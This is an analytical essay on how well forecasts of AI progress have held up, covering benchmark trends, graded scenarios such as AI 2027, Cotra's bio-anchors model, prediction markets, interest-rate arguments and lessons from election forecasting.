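Trend extrapolation requires a judgment about which scale to use. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so it tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Forecasters often work with the odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems failed, because steady progress multiplies them by a constant factor in each period. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 10% to 20%. Todd says one of his mistakes in early 2025 was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%.

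Even on the right scale, one growth rate doesn't fit every benchmark. During the period that the AI Digest survey covered:

- The odds on Cybench and OSWorld rose about eightfold.
- On SWE-bench Verified they rose 3.5-fold.
- On FrontierMath they rose about 34-fold. Most of that came at once, when OpenAI announced o3 and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%.

Someone extrapolating FrontierMath the day before o3 and someone doing it the day after would have given very different forecasts, with the same method.

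METR's time horizons are a better case because they form a longer and smoother series. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 started from 1.5 hours on April 20, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours and thought in October that this was on track. He says so many people forecast too low because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend. His own forecasts therefore tended to fall halfway between the two, but the faster trend has held.

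The most detailed extrapolation to receive a grade is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates AI research during 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), its creators estimated that reality had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so that a year of progress in the scenario took about 18 months. The individual results varied a lot:

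| Prediction in AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
| Growth of METR's 80% time horizon | 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's underlying model, 0.66 times the pace of the published graph |

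The last row has two answers because the graph contained an error. The extrapolation was nearly right, but anyone who relied on the published graph expected much faster progress than occurred.

The 65% figure also depends on how the graders average. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and if every prediction counts equally, the median pace rises to 84%. The creators graded the scenario again in August, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of that increase may reflect faster progress, and some may come from dropping the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the slow SWE-bench result.

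### Does everyone underestimate AI?

Todd's title suggests correcting any forecast of AI progress by assuming that progress will be faster. This would have improved forecasts for MATH in 2021 and FrontierMath in 2026, but made forecasts on other questions worse.

The volunteers predicted higher SWE-bench scores than AI achieved and expected public concern about technology to reach more than three times its actual level. AI 2027 also predicted that public attention to AI would grow faster than it did, which its creators call their biggest error, and overestimated how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies. It predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but its creators found no sign that this had happened. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

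Prominent individuals have predicted progress too early more often than the panels have. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions by well-known figures, and only one came true, an olympiad gold medal by 2025. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Five predictions chosen for the attention they got are a poor sample, and the result depends on the grading, since the list counts a claim that comes true a year late as a miss. Todd judges company leaders to have been only slightly too optimistic, because what they said would take six months tended to take six to 18.

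Less famous enthusiasts made the same kind of error. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%. The annual State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions for the coming year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made since 2018. The report gives no probabilities, so it is hard to say whether that record is good.

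Ajeya Cotra's record for 2026 is more useful because the probabilities are explicit. In January Cotra chose five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. If those numbers were right, about five of the ten should be done by December 31, and about three by mid-August. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), scored on August 13, about four were done, counting two doubtful cases:

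- AI had finished a Pokémon game at roughly a child's speed and solved the hardest problem in the 2026 olympiad.
- It had probably made a passable visual novel, and had proved results good enough for a top mathematics journal, though perhaps without being able to write the paper.
- It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Even a child's birthday party was in doubt.

Cotra concludes that progress was 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics far ahead and logistics about on schedule. Luck could easily produce a difference as small as four against three. Cotra also admits that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

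Forecasts of AI progress have been too low mainly for benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue. They have been about right or too high for robotics, public opinion and open-ended practical work.

Within the first group, how many separate mistakes were there? Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of ability. If so, a model that is better than expected will beat forecasts on many benchmarks at once, as a polling error shows up in many states. Most of the misses can be traced to three surprises:

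1. Language models improved sharply in 2022, which accounts for the MATH and MMLU results and the milestones that ChatGPT reached.
2. Progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, which accounts for most of the panel's misses.
3. AI became able to solve open problems in mathematics in 2026.

In 2025, Todd averaged the fast and slow trends, so nearly all of the resulting predictions were going to be too low if the fast trend held and too high if it didn't. A forecast like that can be reasonable and still miss many times in the same direction.

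But the surprises were not entirely shared across benchmarks. During 2025, the same people, answering on the same day, were too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench. Three surprises in the same direction in five years are also some evidence that forecasters are biased towards caution, though much weaker evidence than dozens of separate misses would be.

Forecasters can also learn, and a group's old bias is then a poor guide to its next forecast. By spring 2026, superforecasters were no longer the group that expected the slowest progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks, at METR's 80% success rate, was 2028, while experts said 2030. Superforecasters also expected AI to beat the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment's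 *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). AI had probably matched that baseline by July, five months after the institute published those dates. Even the superforecasters' date, the earliest of the three, seems to have been a little late, though matching the baseline is easier than beating it.

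## Can forecasts of distant AI milestones be checked?

Anyone can now grade forecasts about AI at the end of 2025, but a forecast that AI will match people at most work by 2045 can't be graded yet, because that will happen at most once, and perhaps decades from now. In the meantime, readers can look at how well people have forecast other subjects over such long periods, and check whether an AI timeline is internally consistent and changes sensibly as news arrives.

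### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

The best evidence on long-range forecasts comes from world politics. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked small groups of professionals to forecast slow changes. One question was whether each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

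They compared specialists with professionals from other fields and with a simple rule that always gave the actual frequency of change. The rule had an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that frequency. These are the average Brier scores (lower is better):

| Topic | Horizon | Changes that happened | Simple rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
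| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores got worse at longer horizons, but partly because more changes had happened by then. A fairer measure is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up commentary by the same team, reports that nuclear specialists fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while non-specialists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On questions about borders, both groups fell from about 0.86 to 0.75.

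The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that specialists can look for the technology and strong motives a country needs to build a bomb, whereas borders change for too many different reasons for general knowledge to help much. Tetlock and colleagues accept this explanation.

AI's inputs, such as computing power, are measurable and have grown steadily. But nobody has built an AI that can do all human work, so there are no past cases to show what conditions lead to one.

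The evidence is also thin. All the nuclear changes came from three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within 25 years, and it did not. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose easy questions in a calm period of history. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others on that question, because they had been less worried about one.

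There is also a warning for anyone who gives probabilities for several dates. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their figure for later dates by less than a constant risk would imply. They may have had reasons to expect the risk to fall, but they more likely stayed too close to their first number. Readers can check AI timelines the same way.

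Older forecasts of technology are even less help. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little to learn from. Many were too vague to grade, and most had no stated confidence level. One forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, but it is unclear whether that counts.

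For shorter horizons, the Good Judgment Project's data are better. In a chart reproduced by Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published Muehlhauser's article, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thinks this fits a slow decline in accuracy beyond one year, but the chart doesn't cover longer horizons. Tetlock had earlier written that experts' accuracy fell toward chance by five years out.

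### Why a market price is a poor AI timeline

The favourite–longshot bias gets worse the longer a bet ties up money. If everyone thinks AI has a 90% chance of reaching some milestone by the end of 2039, a contract that pays $1 if it does should cost about 54 cents today when savings earn 4% a year and the exchange pays no interest. Two other problems remain even if the exchange does pay interest.

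One is settlement, since a contract such as the one on OpenAI achieving AGI also depends on what a company decides to announce.

The event may also change what money is worth. Suppose everyone believes there is a 50% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Suppose they also expect to be so rich afterwards that an extra dollar will be worth only a tenth as much to them as it is now.

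1. Someone buys a contract that pays $1 if transformative AI arrives, at a price of 50 cents.
2. If it arrives, they gain 50 cents, but that is worth only 5 cents to them in today's terms. If it doesn't, they lose 50 cents at full value. The bet is terrible, so nobody takes it.
3. The price falls until the gains and losses balance. At 9 cents, a win brings 91 cents, worth about 9 cents in today's terms, and a loss costs 9 cents.

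The market price is therefore 9%, although everybody believes 50%. If a later dollar were worth half as much as a current one, the price would be 33%. Some investors expect money to be worth more after AI takes off, because people who own assets then might have unusually good uses for it. If a dollar were worth twice as much, the price would be 67%. To infer a probability from the price, a reader has to know which of these views the traders hold.

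### The argument from interest rates

One response is to ignore AI contracts and look at the bond market, which is far larger. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 forum post that interest rates already contain a forecast of transformative AI. Their starting point is a standard equation in economics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they will be dead by then, g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ is how much people dislike uneven consumption over time.

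People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years or if they expect AI to kill everyone. In either case, borrowers should have to offer a higher real interest rate, r. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. When Chow and colleagues put Ajeya Cotra's AI timelines into a version of their interest-rate model that allows for uncertainty, it gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have raised the rate by 13 percentage points. The researchers concluded that either investors thought short timelines very unlikely or the bond market was badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could make a lot of money.

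Some evidence supports the links in this chain. In four countries with inflation-linked bonds, higher real interest rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, though Chow and colleagues note that their data points overlap. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS therapy increased their life expectancy.

Critics mostly dispute that a clever trader could correct interest rates. For example, a trader who is sure that transformative AI will arrive in 2032 might bet that rates will rise.

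1. The trader profits before 2032 only if other people come to agree and push rates up.
2. If other people don't agree in time, the bet pays nothing until AI arrives, when money may be worthless or hardly needed.
3. So the trader is betting on when other people will change their minds, more than on when AI will arrive.

The trader could instead save less and spend more, but world interest rates would hardly change unless tens of millions of savers did the same. On this view, the interest rate is more like a poll of well-off savers than a forecast by the best-informed investors.

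Chow and colleagues reply that the objection holds only if transformative AI arrives so suddenly that investors have no time to notice and push rates up. They add that people who expect it soon should borrow now, since they would benefit even if other investors never came to agree. Both points have some force, but borrowing by a few people barely changes the rate.

Another objection, from *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, is that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, someone who expects AI to produce treatments that add decades of healthy life might save more now to afford them, which would push rates down.

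Events since 2023 have made it harder to infer from interest rates when investors expect transformative AI. Real yields on 30-year US government bonds had risen to nearly 3% by 2026, according to *How Recently Higher Interest Rates Affect Both The Nation’s And Your Portfolios*. In the 2023 model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 percentage points, so someone could interpret the rise of about 1.4 points as investors raising their estimate of that chance from almost zero to a little over 20%.

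Two studies of daily bond prices undermine that reading. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) looked at estimates of the long-run real short-term rate, which have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in these estimates over the three days around each major AI release. If AI news explained the rise, the total should have been positive, but it was between −0.23 and −0.35 percentage points. Government budget news explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

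Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 releases from four AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term yields fell around the release dates. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases after which the forecast date for AGI on Metaculus moved earlier.

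News that AI was arriving sooner therefore seems to have lowered interest rates, whereas by the 2023 argument it should have raised them. In a simple model, this would mean that investors became less optimistic about their future consumption, or less worried about an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi also suggest that AI might shift wealth toward shareholders, leaving bond buyers poorer and keener to save, or might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They can't distinguish these explanations with their data, but they think the reactions show that investors take transformative AI seriously.

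Policymakers also disagree about which way AI will push interest rates. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expects AI to raise the long-run real rate, while Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to hold down inflation and allow lower rates. When experts disagree about whether a forecast should raise or lower a price, nobody can infer the forecast from the price. The 2023 argument is still evidence against the view that investors confidently expected explosive growth within a few years, but it is weak evidence about whether they should have.

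### One survey, two dates

AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about full automation in two ways. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked the same about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers' forecast dates for the two milestones should be close, but they are 69 years apart. If the chance of reaching each milestone were the same every year, the first date would imply about 2.9% a year and the second about 0.7%, so a change of wording cut their estimate of the yearly chance to about a quarter.

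The survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs. One possible reason for the gap is that the occupation question followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made people think of concrete obstacles. The survey doesn't provide one firm date, and a reader who quotes only 2047 or only 2116 is partly reporting the effect of the question's wording.

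The question format also affects forecasts. Researchers' answers tend to imply later dates when they are asked for the probability of an event by a given year than when they are asked for the year by which it has a given probability.

### What went wrong with Cotra's model

A model at least lets readers see why it produces a date. The most influential one of the early 2020s was Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which estimated when companies could afford to train transformative AI. It works in four steps:

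1. **Estimate the computation needed with 2020 methods.** Cotra used several biological comparisons. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation of all our ancestors' nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹.
2. **Estimate how fast better algorithms reduce that requirement.**
3. **Estimate how fast computing gets cheaper and companies spend more on it.**
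4. **Find the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.** Cotra's median was around 2050.

Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He credits Cotra with recognising that AI would improve mainly by using more computing power, and with predicting the AI boom. He thinks the date was much too late, mostly because step 2 underestimated algorithmic progress. Only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote. Its estimate was too low, and Cotra chose an even lower one.

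The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can change a forecast by years. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI needs a million times more effective computing power than companies can afford today. The price of computing halves every two and a half years, spending doubles every two years, and better algorithms halve the computing required every two and a half years. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by about 2.5 each year, so closing the gap takes about 15 years. If algorithms instead halve the requirement every eight months, which is closer to later estimates for language models, the gap closes in about 8 years.

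The first step leaves even more room for error. The lowest and highest biological comparisons differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which would take about 43 years to cover at the slower rate. Cotra weighted each comparison, and no experiment could show what those weights should be.

Some readers suspected that Cotra had unconsciously picked numbers that led to a respectable date. Alexander doubts it, because Cotra had only one study to work from. The suspicion is hard to test, as it would be for any model with several adjustable numbers. Still, critics could find the slow assumption in the model and replace it, which they can't do when a researcher gives only a date, such as "2047".

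Many current models start from METR's time horizons. The simplest version picks a task length that would count as the milestone and works out when the trend will reach it. These are the dates if the trend continues from May 2026, when the horizon at 80% success was 3.1 hours:

| Length of task AI must complete | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | April 2028 | September 2029 |
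| One working year (2,000 hours) | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | July 2030 | September 2033 |

The dates run from 2028 to 2033, a much narrower range than biological comparisons give. The range is narrower partly because the method leaves out the hardest question, whether an AI that can do a year-long software task can also do most other work. The AI Futures Project's model adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which brings the dates forward by an amount nobody has yet measured well.

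### Forecasts in late 2026

On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg has used the term to mean an AI that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person can.

The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026) that in October Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis has proposed a test that few people would pass, in which an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

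The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates in the spring. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that the milestone is reached this century and, if it is, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance by 2039.

| Source | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | AI can do the thinking an ordinary person can | 65% before 2028 |
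| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Prediction market, spring 2026 | OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI | 44% before 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a limited cost | About 20% by 2039 |
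| AI Impacts' survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts' survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |

Averaging these dates would make no sense because they refer to different milestones. Someone could agree with both Legg and the panel, because an AI that thinks as well as an ordinary person may still be worse than a strong lawyer or too expensive to replace one. But anything that meets the panel's standard would presumably meet Legg's too, so it would be inconsistent to give the panel's milestone a higher chance than Legg's by the same date.

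A reader can tell whether two people disagree only if both have answered the same question. Hassabis and Legg work at the same company and may differ mainly in how they define AGI. Wording alone probably doesn't explain the gap between them and the panel, although the researchers' 69-year gap shows how much wording can change a forecast. Hassabis and Legg also lead a company that benefits when people believe AGI is near, but they know its unreleased systems better than outsiders do.

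### Checking a forecast by its revisions

A forecast of a distant AI milestone can fail a test years before the milestone is due, because a good forecast shouldn't change in a direction the forecaster could have predicted. If forecasters expect to give a higher probability next year that the milestone will arrive by a certain date, they should give a higher probability now.

Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that AI will reach a milestone by 2035. Good news next year would raise their forecast to 55%, and bad news would lower it to 25%.

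- If good and bad news are equally likely, next year's forecast averages 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 25, or 40%. Today's forecast is consistent.
- If the forecaster thinks good news has a 70% chance, the average is 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 25, or 46%. They should say 46% today.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 30% for a milestone by 2040 and revises the figure every quarter for three years, by +4, +3, −1, +5, +2, +3, −2, +4, +1, +3, +2 and 0 points. The forecast ends at 54%, with an average change of +2 points. The changes have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, giving the average a standard error of 2.1/√12, or about 0.6. The average is therefore more than three standard errors above zero. A reader who noticed this upward drift halfway through could have improved the forecast by raising it.

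The revisions of a good forecast are uncorrelated, so each quarter's revision is a separate piece of evidence. Asking more people about the same quarter helps much less, since they all react to the same news. The daily scores of an election campaign are not separate evidence either, because they all depend on one result.

The test works on the probability of an event by a fixed date, but it can mislead when applied to the median date. Suppose AI has a constant 5% chance of reaching a milestone each year. The median date is then always about 13.5 years away, so every year without the milestone pushes it back by a year. This predictable drift doesn't mean the forecast is flawed. The probability of reaching the milestone by a fixed date 14 years away starts at 51.2%. After a year, it has risen to 100% in 5% of cases and fallen to 48.7% in the rest, so the average is still 51.2%.

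A sound forecast can also produce a run of small rises. If each update has a 90% chance of raising a forecast by 2 points and a 10% chance of lowering it by 18, the average change is zero, yet the forecast will rise twelve times in a row 28% of the time. To rule this out, a reader needs a longer record or a reason to think that large falls were never likely.

AI timelines have shortened considerably. Todd noted in early 2025 that the typical Metaculus forecast for AGI had gone from about 50 years away in 2020 to about five. In a single year, the date given by AI Impacts' respondents moved from 2060 to 2047 for machines doing every task, and from 2164 to 2116 for every occupation. Cotra's median moved from around 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022.

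Surprising news can justify a large revision to a good forecast, but only so often. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, their forecast should later reach 50% no more than one time in five. If it reached 50% more often than that, the original figure should have been higher. So if the Metaculus crowd gave AGI by the early 2030s a 10% chance in 2020 and 50% in 2025, either something fairly unlikely happened or the crowd's 2020 forecast was too low. One such rise isn't enough to tell which.

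ChatGPT came out between the two AI Impacts surveys, so respondents had news to react to. Cotra's change is more of a warning sign, since she attributed it mostly to further thought and discussion, and less to events in the world. Further thought is a legitimate reason to revise a forecast, but a reader in 2020 could have suspected that it would bring the date closer, because other researchers already expected AI sooner.

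The data from Andrews and Farboodi allow a rough test of Metaculus. AI companies release new models several times a year, and forecasters know this, so a typical release shouldn't change their forecasts in a predictable direction. The forecast date for AGI moved earlier around some releases and later around others, as it should. But on a separate question, the evidence suggests that forecasters became more confident on average that human-level AI would exist before 2040, even around the releases that moved the AGI date later. If so, they were repeatedly surprised by progress they should have expected. Andrews and Farboodi call this evidence only suggestive, and the 30 releases came during three years of unusually fast progress, so many may have been better than forecasters could reasonably have expected.

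Passing the test doesn't show that a forecast is good. Someone who says 10% every quarter until 2040, whatever happens, will pass because the forecast never drifts. A lack of drift deserves some credit only if the forecaster has also revised the number both up and down in response to news, by about as much as the news justified.

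## Which election lessons hold for AI questions

Seven features of elections help explain who forecasts them well. AI questions share some of these features, but which ones depends on the question. The table shows which features apply to three AI questions: the best score on a named benchmark at the end of next year, the revenue of the leading AI companies on the same date, and the date when AI will match people at most work ("human-level AI").

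| Feature of elections | Benchmark score next year | Lab revenue next year | Date of human-level AI | Does the election lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent independent measurement | Mostly | Partly | No | In part |
| Money at stake | Little | Little on exchanges | Little | Yes, as a warning about thin markets |
| Short horizon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clear resolution | Mostly | Mostly | No | In part |
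| Repeated scoring | Yes | A few results a year | No | Yes |
| Known base rates | A few years of trends | Few similar companies | None | In part |
| Little private information | No | No | Partly | No |

Election forecasters do well when they start from the polls and correct for known errors. The same method works for AI benchmarks because outsiders can rerun the tests, though their results may differ from the lab's. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored about 25% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured 18.7%. Revenue figures appear less often and come from the companies themselves. The method doesn't work for human-level AI, because no agreed scale measures how close AI is to it.

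Heavily traded election markets are harder to beat than thinly traded ones, and AI markets are thinly traded. Asterisk found dozens of markets on which company would have the top model on a given date, with about $25 million traded in total, less than 1% of the volume of Polymarket's 2024 presidential market. Kalshi's version runs for a week at a time and settles by users' votes on Arena, so even an accurate price would help few people make a decision.

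The lesson about horizons applies with more force to AI. Even when a vote is only months away, early poll leads shrink and markets underprice favourites. AI questions can look decades ahead, much further than election forecasts do.

Officials count votes by the same rules each time, but an AI question can change before it is resolved. The AI Digest volunteers gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from persuasive AI. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question was never resolved. That July, a major update changed most of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. Revenue questions are clearer, though people can confuse annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) with the year's total.

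AI forecasts can be scored more often than presidential election forecasts, because benchmarks produce dozens of results a year and presidential elections only one every four years. But the errors still come in clusters. The volunteers could give ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did, with an average of 81%, which is very good calibration. On revenue, only 58% did, but all 111 revenue ranges were forecasts of the same outcome, so the misses should be counted as one error rather than dozens.

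Election modellers can look up how far polls have missed since 1998 and set their margins of error accordingly. Forecasters of AI benchmarks have a few years of trends, which rose at very different speeds. Forecasters of AI revenue have little to go on, because few companies have grown almost fivefold in a year from a base of $6 billion. Forecasters of human-level AI have no past cases to use.

### Insiders, and tests that labs can train for

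Election lessons apply least well where insiders have private information. Many near-term AI questions are less like predicting a vote count than predicting whom a former president will endorse next. Campaign staff can already answer the endorsement question, as CNN noted in a report quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Raise Insider Trading Fears* (2026). Similarly, staff at an AI lab see a model's scores before its release, and the lab's finance department knows its revenue.

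Some insiders have traded on such knowledge. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. It based this on signs such as account age and bet size, so some of these traders may be innocent. Fortune (2026) reported that US prosecutors charged a Google engineer in May 2026 with making more than $1.2 million on Polymarket using the company's unpublished search-trend data.

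Trades by insiders make prices more accurate, as they do when politicians bet on their own plans. If the price of an AI contract jumps without public news, the jump deserves attention, provided the market is active enough that moving the price takes a lot of money. A steady price is weaker evidence that no release is coming, because company rules keep many of the best-informed people from trading.

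Insiders can also change the result. A lab can release a model just before or just after a question's year-end deadline, and it can decline to publish a benchmark score. A forecast of the best published score is therefore partly a forecast of what a few companies will do.

Another problem with benchmarks is that labs can train towards them or stop using them. Both happened to SWE-bench Verified, the set of software faults that AI Digest asked about. OpenAI announced in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, that it was abandoning the benchmark. It had checked the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests, which reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem properly would score around 84%, below the AI Digest volunteers'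 median forecast of 88% for the end of 2025.

Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty and doubted that these were holding scores down. It also found that models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. Both findings can be true if some models passed faulty tests by luck or from memory. OpenAI also complained that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions.

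OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a 13-fold increase in the odds of solving a problem. OpenAI then began checking SWE-bench Pro for the same kinds of faults.

A forecaster has to guess the direction of these effects. Training towards a test makes the score rise faster than the ability it is supposed to measure, faulty problems hold down scores near the top of the scale, and the series of scores ends if a lab abandons the test.

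### Whose skill carries over

People who agree about these differences still disagree about whom to follow on AI questions.

Some people think forecasting skill is general, so they would follow forecasters with proven records. In the IARPA tournament, elite forecasters beat ordinary ones by a wide margin on a broad mix of world events. They are also less likely to be too optimistic about a field, as the climate specialists were about hydrogen and carbon removal. AI systems have now caught up with the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, which also suggests that the skill doesn't depend on the subject.

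AI is a hard case for the view that readers should follow forecasters with good records. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls it "a forecasting anomaly" because the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and in September it seems to have solved one. Proven forecasters also disagree with one another, so a reader who follows people with good records still has to choose among them. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that his own group, Samotsvety, expected much more from AI than the superforecasters recruited by the Forecasting Research Institute.

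Others put knowledge of the field first, at least when trends break. A general forecaster sees that scores have risen slowly, while a specialist may know that labs have just found a better way to train models. This would explain why the specialists gave the AI results of 2022 to 2025 about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. But specialists don't reliably predict breaks either. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to take three decades to solve a Millennium-type problem.

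The remaining camp trusts measured trends over anyone's judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, even the median forecast of all participants did not beat a rule that continued the current trend. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) credits the best AI forecasters' success largely to taking straight lines on a logarithmic graph seriously, even when they implied outcomes that sounded like science fiction.

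Nardo also explains where extrapolating trends stops working. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* was right about chatbots, models that reason in written notes, and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but its forecasts about politics and culture were mostly wrong. Nardo expects politics and the economy to matter more and more to the course of AI, and neither follows many steady trends.

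Researchers could test the three views against each other by fixing a long list of AI questions a year ahead and putting them to proven forecasters who know little about AI, AI specialists without a forecasting record, and people with both AI expertise and a forecasting record. They would also apply a trend rule, written down in advance, to the same questions.

- If skill is general, the proven forecasters should beat the specialists on most questions.
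- If field knowledge matters when trends break, the specialists should win where the trend rule misses badly. The scoring must also count the breaks that they predicted and that never came, since people who expect breakthroughs everywhere will always look good on the breakthroughs.
- If trends are best, no group should beat the rule.

It would take a long time to learn which group forecasts better. Suppose each event has a 25% chance and the worse group says 10%, a gap close to the one between specialists and superforecasters in 2022. By the formula used for election forecasts, the difference between the groups reaches two standard errors after about 133 independent questions. If the errors on a hundred questions in the same year have a correlation of 0.1, those questions carry as much information as nine independent ones, so the comparison would take about 15 years at a hundred questions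 a year. A very large miss by one group would settle it sooner.

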